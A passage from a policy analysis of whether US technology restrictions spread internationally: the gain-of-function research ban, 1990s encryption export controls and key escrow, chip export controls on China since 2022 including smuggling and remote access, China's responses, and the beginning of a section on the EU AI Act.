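Enforcement relies heavily on self-reporting, as it does under the Montreal Protocol. Scientists must declare in writing whether a proposal falls under the definition, and the board may check up to a quarter of the proposals declared to fall outside it. Universities with federal funding must also report similar research funded by other sources. Purely computational work, including using software to design new organisms, remains legal and eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign country or institution of concern.

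The ban does not cover companies that take no federal money. The government only encourages them to apply equivalent safeguards, and it acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would require new legislation. An American company that meets the existing safety rules may therefore be able to run experiments that Washington is asking foreign governments to end.

American scientists disagree about the policy. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology welcomes a step towards holding the rest of the world to American standards. But he would rather spend money on safer laboratories than prohibit research that could help detect and treat disease. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks agencies could apply the policy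 too permissively or too restrictively, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The government gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions. The 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and the review board are in place.

### What other governments did

Other governments also debated this research, and some started before the American pause. In 2012 the Dutch government required the Rotterdam team to get an export licence before it published its bird flu results. Germany's national ethics council recommended a law on dangerous research in May 2014, five months before the pause, but the government did not pass one.

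China's biosecurity law took effect in April 2021. It sorts biotechnology research by risk and requires researchers to register the riskier kinds or get approval for them. Unlike the American rules, it applies no matter who funds the research. But it regulates the research without pausing it, and it took effect more than three years after the American pause ended, so Covid-19 is a more likely cause of the law than the American example.

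In July 2026 the United States made its broadest request yet for other countries to follow its limits. The policy calls for an end to the research worldwide, whoever funds it, and the health department, HHS, used a joint statement to encourage "international partners" to do the same. The State Department helped announce the policy, as The Standard reported in *US curbs virus research Trump blamed for Covid pandemic* (2026). No matching ban was known elsewhere by early December, but that proves little after only four months. The Soviet Union took sixteen months to change its position after Nixon's announcement. The lack of imitators during the three years of the first pause is better evidence that other countries do not readily follow such limits.

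### Why only one of the limits found partners

The simplest explanation for the earlier failure is that the United States gave other countries nothing to join. It presented the 2014 pause as temporary while experts studied the risks, and a foreign government that waited for the result would have seen the United States resume funding in 2017. Nixon, by contrast, renounced biological weapons permanently and then had them destroyed. Other governments could also respond by signing a treaty, because Britain had already proposed a draft in Geneva, where the Soviet Union was negotiating.

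An American treaty proposal in 2014 would still have faced a harder problem, because many virologists think gain-of-function research helps them prepare for pandemics, whereas Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons had little value. In the summer of 2014, hundreds of scientists signed rival statements for and against restricting the research. A government that copied the American pause would have given up research that might lead to vaccines, on the advice of only one side. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health described a similar division over the 2025 order, with some researchers welcoming stricter rules and others fearing that they would stop useful, fairly safe studies.

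American grants have given the limits some reach abroad. They work like supplier leverage, because a foreign laboratory that wants the money has to accept the conditions. Under the 2026 policy, it must show that its safety standards are at least as good as American ones. But the United States has cut off this funding in China, so it can no longer use grants to influence the laboratories it worries about most. Its accusations about Wuhan also make China less likely to copy the American ban, since doing so could look like an admission of guilt.

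One kind of research covered by the new ban does resemble the weapons of 1969. The ban forbids funding for work to create mirror organisms, which are microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. They might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Nobody has made one, no industry depends on them, and some of the scientists who worked towards them have since warned against continuing. But 虎嗅网 reported in September 2026 that scientists disagreed about whether to ban the research at this stage, and that no government had yet passed a law against it. If limits spread because what they forbid has little value, other countries are likely to adopt this part of the American policy well before the rest.

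## American encryption controls that other countries declined to copy

Strong encryption requires only an ordinary computer and a program that anyone can copy, whereas research on dangerous viruses requires a laboratory. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption by restricting exports and by urging other governments to secure police access to encrypted messages. Those governments accepted a weak version of the export limits in 1998 but never agreed to the police access. By the end of 2000 the United States had abandoned most of its own export restrictions.

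### Long keys and spare keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. On a computer the key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. If the system is well designed, an eavesdropper has no better method than trying every possible key. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try.

A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. Diffie and Landau (2005) estimate in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that a personal computer of 1992 could try them all in about a month. At the same speed, trying every 56-bit key would take 65,536 times as long, or more than 5,000 years. The American government adopted the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. But computers got faster, and by 1998 a machine that cost $250,000 to build could find a DES key, and customers wanted 128-bit keys.

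Even weak encryption was a nuisance to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Its equipment has a fraction of a second to check whether a message is worth recording, and this filtering fails when too many messages are encrypted.

Key escrow was meant to let police read encrypted messages however long the key was. Users would leave a spare key with a third party, which would give it to police who had legal authority to request it. In April 1993 the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced a voluntary version for telephones, which became known as the Clipper chip. It used 80-bit keys, about 16 million times harder to find than DES keys, and the government kept a copy of each key, split into two parts. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the attorney general chose a standards agency and the Treasury to hold the parts.

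The administration adopted the chip in February 1994 and let companies export it to most countries, but few customers wanted it. According to EFF, a digital-rights organisation, researchers found flaws in its security, and the proposal was dead by 1996. Foreign buyers had reason to avoid it because both holders of the spare keys were American agencies.

### An export limit that worked at home

American law did not limit encryption inside the country. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the administration used export rules to influence the domestic market too, because most companies did not want to make separate versions for American and foreign customers. This is Bradford's non-divisibility, except that here a rule about foreign sales affected products sold in the country that made the rule.

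The limits loosened in steps, most of which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes:

| Date | Longest key for ordinary exports | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | Quick approval for products using two approved methods |
| Late 1996 | 56 bits | The company promises to develop products with spare keys within two years; products that already have them may use any length |
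| Late 1998 | 56 bits | No promise needed; longer keys for banks, insurers and some other customers |
| January 2000 | Any length | A technical review first; no sales to seven states that Washington accused of supporting terrorism; tighter rules for government customers |
| October 2000 | Any length | Hardly any restrictions on sales to 23 countries, including the members of the European Union |

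Lotus negotiated its own compromise with the NSA so that it could sell its Notes software abroad with 64-bit keys. The NSA agreed on condition that each message carried 24 of those bits in a form the agency could read, which left it only 40 bits to search, while anyone else had 64. Lotus published the arrangement, which *Differential Workfactor Cryptography* (Kaufman, 1996) describes, but it still caused trouble with the Swedish government.

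### The envoy and the OECD

The US government wanted other governments to adopt spare keys too, so it took the matter to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which then had 29 mostly rich members. The IEEE's *Summary report on the OECD ad hoc meeting of experts on cryptography* (1996) excerpts a report in which Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, called the OECD's first expert meeting on the subject "the brainchild of U.S. policymakers".

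In November 1996 President Clinton appointed David Aaron, his ambassador to the OECD, as special envoy for cryptography. Aaron's instructions, recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Transcript of a Signal From Washington to the US Embassies* (1996), were to promote "a global key recovery architecture". Key recovery was the new name for key escrow. His talking points for a meeting in London appear in Cyber-Rights' *Transcript of a US Presentation given at a US/UK Government Meeting*. He was to say that OECD guidelines recognising a right of lawful access would help win over countries such as Japan. He was also to admit that the American government was in no position to make key recovery compulsory at home, which meant that the United States was asking other countries to commit to a system it could only encourage.

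In January 1997 Aaron told a security conference that America's allies supported the idea (*U.S. Encryption Envoy Seeks Industry Cooperation*, 1997). *U.S. Rebuffed in Global Proposal For Eavesdropping on the Internet* (Markoff, 1997) names Britain and France as the main backers. France already had a law requiring spare keys, and Britain was circulating a plan to license all private encryption. But Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland had policies that protected privacy, and Germany's ministries disagreed with one another.

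The result, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy* (1997), lets national policies provide for lawful access but takes no position on whether governments "should, or should not" pass such laws. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy advocate who had advised the OECD, overstated the outcome when he told Markoff that its members had explicitly rejected the American proposal. Baker, who had been on the American delegation, conceded that it had probably done more to raise awareness than to win an endorsement. In October, the European Commission's *Towards A European Framework for Digital Signatures And Encryption* (1997) added that restrictions would not wholly prevent criminals from using encryption.

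### Half a success at Wassenaar

The Americans had more success with export limits. During the Cold War, the Western allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, which treated encryption as a munition. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, had 33 members, including former Soviet bloc countries. The members kept a common list of goods to control, but each government made its own licensing decisions, and mass-market encryption software was exempt.

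In Vienna in December 1998, the members ended that exemption for mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits and freed other products with keys of up to 56 bits. Washington and Bonn both claimed victory. Aaron said the agreement went a long way towards "leveling the playing field for exporters" (USIS Washington File, *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision*, 1998). The German economics ministry stressed in a press release that controls had been relaxed and that "certain states" had failed to get special treatment for products with spare keys (translated in Kuner, *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar*, 1998).

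Both accounts are accurate. The United States had persuaded 32 other governments to put mass-market encryption on the list, so the control did spread through law. But the 64-bit limit would lapse after two years unless the members renewed it, software in the public domain stayed exempt, and a government that disliked the rule could license exports freely.

The United States began relaxing its encryption export controls before anyone could see how other countries would apply the controls. A bill to free most encryption exports was heading for a vote in the House of Representatives when, on 16 September 1999, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. The new regulations appeared in January 2000. In June the European Union announced an end to encryption export controls among its members and close partners, and the United States followed in July with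 similar terms so that its companies would not fall behind. Wassenaar members later extended the exemption to mass-market products with longer keys, and BIS, the American export-control bureau, amended its rules to match.

### Products that were already abroad

The controls could not keep strong encryption from foreigners who already had it. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer with no background in the field, had written an email program called PGP with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A grand jury investigated him for over a year and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed PGP's source code in a typeface that a scanner could read, and the government did not object. Other strong encryption methods came from abroad, such as IDEA, a Swiss method that uses 128-bit keys. Wolfe, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the controls futile for this reason.

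The best-known count of foreign encryption products is a George Washington University study, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999). It found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of them used methods stronger than DES. The researchers bought or downloaded some of the foreign products and judged them about as good as American ones on average. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work.

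The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption (Section 742.15)* accepted the 1997 count of 656 foreign products, against 963 American ones, but maintained that American encryption was better on the whole. It also conceded that few customers checked the quality of the encryption before they bought. They chose by price, features and advertised strength, and a product limited to 40 bits was at a disadvantage on the last of these. In any case, the president had authorized officials in 1996 to refuse an export even where a comparable foreign product existed.

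Estimates of lost sales varied even more:

- The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, published the largest in April 1998. Gillogly (1998), in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*, passed on its figure of at least $35 billion over five years. The Netly News' *Afternoon Line* (1998) gave the top of the range as $96 billion, or $140 billion with the cost of key escrow.
- The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that compulsory key escrow would cost consumers between $200 million and $2 billion a year. Over five years that is at most $10 billion, against the $44 billion that the institute's figures imply.
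- The Bureau of Export Administration refused applications worth only about $2 million in the 1998 fiscal year and approved about $2 billion.

Licence refusals are a poor measure of lost sales, because a company does not apply for a licence to make a sale it has already lost. A presidential advisory panel, whose report Hoffman and colleagues reprint, noted that foreign buyers might allow 30 days for bids, while licence reviews often took 90. The institute's totals probably overstate the harm to the country. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* notes that the economic cost of a lost export is usually a fraction of its price, since the workers and capital can be used elsewhere.

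The panel thought the larger danger was that a foreign company could use encryption to capture a whole line of business, which a count of products would not show. Its example was Brokat, a German company founded in 1994 that sold banks a package adding strong encryption to the weak export versions of American browsers. By 1998 Brokat had half of the European internet banking market, though encryption brought in a tenth or less of its revenue. The American limits benefited such companies and the governments that taxed them, so copying the limits would have hurt both.

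### Who wanted the rule

DuPont and the American tuna fleet wanted their foreign rivals to bear the same burden they did. Microsoft, Intel and other American technology companies complained just as loudly about unequal rules, but they asked for repeal. They had good reason to, since a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and equal limits on Siemens or Brokat would not have stopped customers from using free programs. Many customers also disliked spare keys, whereas spray can customers did not care which gas the can used.

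In DeSombre's terms, the controls had no bootleggers, and most of the likely Baptists, the privacy and consumer groups, opposed them. Support came from the FBI and the NSA. This was the kind of case Stevis meant when he objected that state agencies can lead on their own. The two agencies could start the campaign and keep it going for years, but they could not keep the policy in place once Congress turned against it.

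Their interest in spying also made other governments suspicious. The advisory panel reported that foreign customers were often told, sometimes by their own governments, that every American product had a back door. Diffie and Landau give more weight to the exposure of ECHELON, a network through which the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries intercepted commercial communications. They argue that the exposure united Europeans who had disagreed about encryption. It may well have hastened the European decontrol of 2000. But it cannot explain why the OECD declined to endorse spare keys, because the report to the European Parliament that they cite dates from April 1999, two years after that decision.

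The rule was under threat in American courts. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that publishing source code was speech and that the government could not demand a licence for it. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999. Other courts had ruled differently, and the outcome depended on whether they saw code mainly as expression or as a working device. The appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the new regulations let the government ask it to drop the case. Bernstein's challenge helps to explain why the government gave up, but not why other countries had not joined.

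Governments also had no way to check whether others were keeping the rule. A program can be copied without removing the original and sent across a border in seconds without passing through customs. Port inspectors could find a missing ballast tank, and air monitors could detect CFC-11, but no similar check would reveal a copy of PGP on a disk in Helsinki. The American effort failed before verification became an issue, though, because most other governments had not agreed that the limit was worth having. Better verification would not have changed their minds. The strongest explanation is that encryption products were already on sale abroad and there were profits to be made from selling more.

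### A dominant seller without leverage

The claim that large markets spread rules depends on foreign producers having to follow a country's rules to sell there. The United States dominated the world software market throughout this period, but its encryption controls restricted exports and set no conditions on imports, so their failure to spread does not contradict the claim. Check Point of Israel and Data Fellows of Finland both sold in the United States without having to weaken their encryption. Check Point earned 45 percent of its revenue there in early 1999, and Data Fellows' customers included the US Air Force and NASA.

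To use access to the American market as leverage, Washington would have had to ban domestic use of strong encryption that lacked spare keys, then apply the ban to imports. The administration circulated a draft bill for domestic controls in 1997, but Congress was moving in the opposite direction. The case therefore does not test the claim about market size.

The United States did try to use its leverage as a supplier, but buyers could go elsewhere, as they could with reactors. American browsers and operating systems were hard to replace, but a bank could keep its American browser and add German encryption to it.

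Openly released AI models are as easy to copy as PGP was. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in a file, and once a developer publishes that file, nobody can recall it or count the copies. The best open models trail the leading closed ones by some months, so they are already useful to people a government might want to keep from having them. The free-speech argument may be weaker for weights than it was for Bernstein's code, because a programmer can read source code and learn from it, while a list of billions of numbers means little to a reader.

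Zimmermann could write PGP on his own, but training a leading AI model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, and the buildings and their power supply are hard to hide. A government can therefore find the places where a rival might train a model, even if it cannot tell from outside what the chips are doing. This makes a limit on training easier to check than a limit on copying, provided the training limit applies before the weights are published. An AI agreement with Wassenaar's exemption for public-domain software would not cover models with published weights, which spread most easily.

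## American controls on advanced chips since 2022

Only a few companies can design or make the chips that train leading AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has used this concentration to keep the best chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The Netherlands and Japan adopted part of the American policy within a year. China built up export controls of its own.

### Why so few companies matter

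Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the leading AI chips, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes them. Chip designers everywhere depend on software from three companies that do most of their work in the United States.

Chip factories depend on machines from a few suppliers. A lithography machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on silicon, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Dutch and Japanese companies together had more than 99 percent of the market for the main lithography machines in 2019. American companies dominate other steps, such as etching. Another CSIS paper, *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, puts the combined American, Dutch and Japanese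 share of advanced chipmaking equipment sales at nearly 90 percent.

Newcomers rarely challenge the companies that make chipmaking machines, because a rival machine can cost billions of dollars to develop and win only a small share of the market. But no single country makes all the machines a chip factory needs. The United States could disrupt Chinese chipmaking by itself, but it could not keep Dutch and Japanese companies from developing replacements for the American machines.

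### American law in foreign factories

The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to goods that companies make abroad with American technology. If a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan that uses American machines, the factory needs an American licence to deliver the chip, even though the chip has never been in the United States. A factory that ignored the rule would risk losing the machines, spare parts and engineers it depends on.

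The United States had already used the rule against Huawei's chip design business, forcing it out of the market for several years. In December 2024 it extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin chip. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* notes that a chip made on American machines counts as American-origin, a category that therefore includes effectively every chip on earth. The nuclear export law of 1978 had no comparable reach over a French company selling a French reactor.

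### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted China's access to AI chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them and the parts for building those machines. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* describes how each restriction closed a way around another. China might design its own chips if it could not buy Nvidia's, so the United States restricted the design software. China might also build better factories at home if foreign ones refused to make its chips, so the United States restricted the machines and their parts.

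A chip needed a licence if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule set both conditions because training a large model requires many fast chips working together, while a games console needs only one. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which was as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The government later judged that such chips were nearly as good for training, and it restricted them too in October 2023.

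Officials presented the controls as a military measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), cited weapons of mass destruction, military planning and surveillance. But the controls also covered civilian buyers throughout China. In 2015 the United States had barred Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but the centres got them through shell companies.

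### What brought the Dutch and the Japanese along

The United States consulted its allies but acted first. According to CSIS, it did so because Chinese factories were already buying equipment as fast as they could, and because Washington wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself. In late January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join. The three governments did not publish the agreement, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) expected the two allies to draft their own measures rather than adopt the American ones.

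The Netherlands and Japan both risked losing business in China, a large customer. China's ambassador in The Hague had warned in March 2022 that China "won't just swallow this". The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China’s Access* reported that both governments feared that foreign competitors would take their place in the Chinese market. An agreement among the three main suppliers removed much of that danger because it would cover the most likely competitors.

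The Netherlands and Japan also had less to gain from staying out than France and Germany had in the nuclear trade. French and German reactors could replace American ones immediately. Dutch and Japanese machines mostly did a different job from the American ones, so their makers would have needed at least a year or two, and a great deal of money, to produce replacements. The Dutch had also already been refusing to license EUV machines for China since 2019, after American lobbying.

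American pressure may have mattered as much. Many foreign machines contain American parts, so the United States could threaten to use the foreign direct product rule if persuasion failed. In December 2024, it restricted South Korean sales of some equipment and memory chips to China but offered a possible exemption if South Korea adopted equivalent controls. In 2022, it also offered a reward by letting Taiwanese and South Korean companies keep supplying their own advanced factories in China for a year.

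The limited number of suppliers probably made agreement possible, and the American threat helps explain why it took less than four months. The Dutch could agree without sharing Washington's reasoning. American officials had stressed nuclear weapons partly because European law lets a member state act alone against them, but the Netherlands relied on a broader clause about public security when it issued its rule in June 2023.

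### Where alignment stopped

The allies copied the list of machines and little else.

| | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced machines | Need a licence, which officials normally refuse to Chinese-owned factories | Need a licence; Japan made no general commitment to refuse |
| Older machines for an advanced factory | Need a licence | No matching rule |
| Named Chinese chip companies | Face restrictions through a blacklist, the Entity List | Face no public equivalent |
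| Citizens who help advanced Chinese factories | Need a licence | Free to help, except with weapons of mass destruction |
| Goods made in other countries | Covered by the foreign direct product rule | No meaningful equivalent |

The last difference can undo a control. In 2019 Japan began requiring licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal.

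The allies were also slower. Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, and Chinese factories used the time to stock up. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

The agreement has not grown into a wider regime. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which once adopted American encryption limits, decides by consensus and includes Russia, so Russia can block new controls. The European Commission has admitted that the European Union lacks the legal powers to adopt uniform export controls, so each member state decides for itself. In late 2026, ASML could still sell China some of its immersion machines, the most advanced type after EUV.

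### Washington changes course

In January 2025, its last month in office, the Biden administration tried to extend the chip controls to the whole world. Its rule let eighteen close allies buy unlimited AI chips, set quotas for most other countries, and barred sales to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Regulatory Review's *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025) relayed a hope that other countries would enact similar measures.

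Many of them objected instead. The top tier left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members. In May 2025, after protests from industry and foreign partners, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of the rule, including the control on model weights, only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

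Policy on sales to China changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. In July it allowed the sales again, and in August it arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue. That December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the US government received 25 percent. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that officials were still allowing H200 sales case by case a year later, while the newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

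Congress is now trying to make the remaining limits harder to reverse. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three measures to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) called this a new escalation in the technology rivalry. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December.

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) also promises faster exports to allies.
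- The MATCH Act would ban exports of all ASML's immersion machines to China.
- The Chip Security Act, as its sponsors introduced it in 2025, would require exported chips to have a means of confirming their location.

In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expected Congress to pass all three by the end of the year.

These reversals give allies a reason to hesitate. The Dutch and Japanese agreed to forgo sales partly because American companies were forgoing them too. ASML may not sell China the machines that print the most advanced chips, but Nvidia may now sell China the H200, which is made with those machines, and the American government takes a share of the proceeds. A government considering the next American request has to consider whether Washington will keep its own restrictions for as long as the ally is losing sales.

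The damage so far is easy to exaggerate. The equipment controls, the part that allies copied, have stayed in place. Many of the partners offended by the tier rule were pleased when the United States dropped it. But the MATCH Act would have the American government decide what a Dutch company may sell, which suggests that the bill's supporters no longer expect the Dutch government to go further voluntarily.

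### Smuggled and rented chips

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time Huang had acknowledged that advanced chips were being smuggled to China.

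Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of the inquiry, but did not get a number. McGuire, a former official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the suspicious circumstances. In October 2023 the United States barred sales to companies with Chinese headquarters anywhere in the world. Three weeks later a new owner registered in Singapore took over Megaspeed, and four days later the company became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Huang said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Investigators have not yet established whether Nvidia missed or ignored the warning signs.

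McGuire concludes that a government should not leave enforcement to the seller. The Commerce Department can ask to inspect a foreign buyer. Under a 2022 policy, a company goes on a warning list if its government blocks the inspection for 60 days, and it can move to the Entity List after a further 60-day process. This gives American officials some means of verification without a treaty. It works poorly against a buyer whose paperwork looks legitimate but who passes the chips on, because a server is much easier to move than a reactor or a tanker.

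A Chinese company may not need to smuggle advanced chips if it can rent access to them abroad. Opening the hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using such chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). New American rules had taken effect two weeks before the hearing, on 19 November. They require a licence to send AI chips to those three countries, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Suppliers also need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries.

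The rules define "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is equal to about 760 H100s, far fewer than a developer would use to train a leading model. The rules count linked data centres together, but a Chinese company could still rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected ones.

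Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the Senate committee, whose inquiry continues, had authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### China's own chips

In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor made in China. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* treats the launch as the company's return to a business that American controls had closed to it. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC made the processor with a 7-nanometre process, two generations beyond the 14-nanometre technology that the 2022 controls tried to shut down. SMIC printed the fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, without EUV machines.

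Critics warned in 2022 that a ban would send Nvidia's Chinese revenue to Chinese rivals and fund their development. Nvidia then made about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. CSIS accepted the reasoning but expected the controls on software and machines to hold the rivals back. Both sides can point to evidence since then, as Chinese companies make usable AI chips but still need foreign machines. That need is why Congress wants to cut off the immersion machines too.

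China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began before the controls. In 2018 the United States nearly put the Chinese telecoms company ZTE out of business by cutting off its American parts, and Chinese leaders concluded that more such measures would follow. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* quotes an American official on the intensity of the effort before October 2022: "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven." The controls probably gave Chinese chipmakers more customers, because buyers could no longer get the better American chips. Beijing has also encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips. In 2025 its regulators discouraged them from buying some of the weaker chips that Nvidia was still allowed to sell them.

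China's success with AI models is poor evidence that the controls have failed. The Chinese company DeepSeek impressed the industry in January 2025 with a model trained on Nvidia H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023. Chinese developers have also used stockpiled, rented and smuggled chips, so it is hard to say how they would have done under controls without these gaps.

### China adopts the method

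China has copied the American controls, though not to limit AI. CSIS counts at least five Chinese laws since 2020 that strengthen the country's economic weapons, and finds that the latest update to its export control law copied several important American powers. China can now restrict exports to a particular country, blacklist foreign companies and apply its rules to goods outside its borders. On some of these points, its law is closer to America's than Dutch or Japanese law is.

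China has leverage as a supplier of minerals, much as the West does as a supplier of chipmaking machines. It produces nearly all the world's gallium, a metal that some chips require. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their rule, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. In December 2024 it banned sales of both metals to the United States, one day after Washington tightened its chip controls. In October 2025 it announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule, under which some foreign-made goods would need licences if Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. China suspended the rule the following month as part of a trade truce.

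The timing of these measures is good evidence of a response to American policy. The case is less clear for the controls on AI technology that China proposed on 16 October 2026. They would revise a catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports that China has kept since 2001, so the method is not wholly American. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, lists some that companies could not export at all:

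- the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data
- AI agents that serve defence, central government work or critical infrastructure
- the design of AI chips with stacked components

China's draft export controls would require a licence to export restricted technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers running a restricted model on computers abroad but not foreign customers' access to it through a programming interface. Chinese companies could therefore continue selling foreign customers access to their models while keeping the technology in China. A separate rule requiring exporters to register in advance took effect on the day of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026).

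China's commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026). Officials also spoke of preventing "misuse and abuse" (Chan, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, 2026). American officials use similar language. But the catalogue governs only what leaves China, so a Chinese developer could comply fully while building any model it liked for use at home.

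### Denying a rival and limiting oneself

The American controls have the same gap, because they cost American companies sales but don't require any American developer to train a smaller model or delay a dangerous one. The bans on CFC sprays and single-hull tankers, and Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, first restricted the United States itself, whereas the chip controls target China and are meant to preserve an American lead. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who oversaw them, said of China in December 2023, "No way are we going to let them catch up."

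The Dutch and Japanese decisions are therefore weak evidence that other countries would follow an American limit on AI itself. Those governments agreed to withhold machines from a third country, but nobody asked them to restrict their own AI developers. The decisions do show that a few suppliers who control nearly all of an important input can act together within a year, even without a treaty or an inspection agency.

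After four years of American chip controls meant to hold China back, Chinese officials may see an American proposal to limit frontier models as another such measure. The United States could answer that suspicion only by accepting the same limit itself, in a form that China could verify.

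## AI laws of the European Union and of American states

The European Union's AI Act applies to AI sold in Europe, whether the company is European, American or Chinese. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel called for an AI equivalent of the GDPR, the EU data protection law that several other countries have copied. The act became law in August 2024, but some of its main duties do not yet apply, so its influence abroad is still uncertain. Since September 2025 three American states have passed narrower laws on the most capable models, and the later two closely follow the first.

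### What the AI Act requires, and when

The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and for particular uses of AI. Most developers of general-purpose models must document them, and all must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 operations to train. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the dangers, secure the model and report serious incidents.

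High-risk uses include hiring, grading students, assessing credit and some police work, as well as AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. A company that sells such a system must manage the system's risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and, before selling the system, show that it meets the rules.

| Duties | Original start | Start after the July 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
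| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
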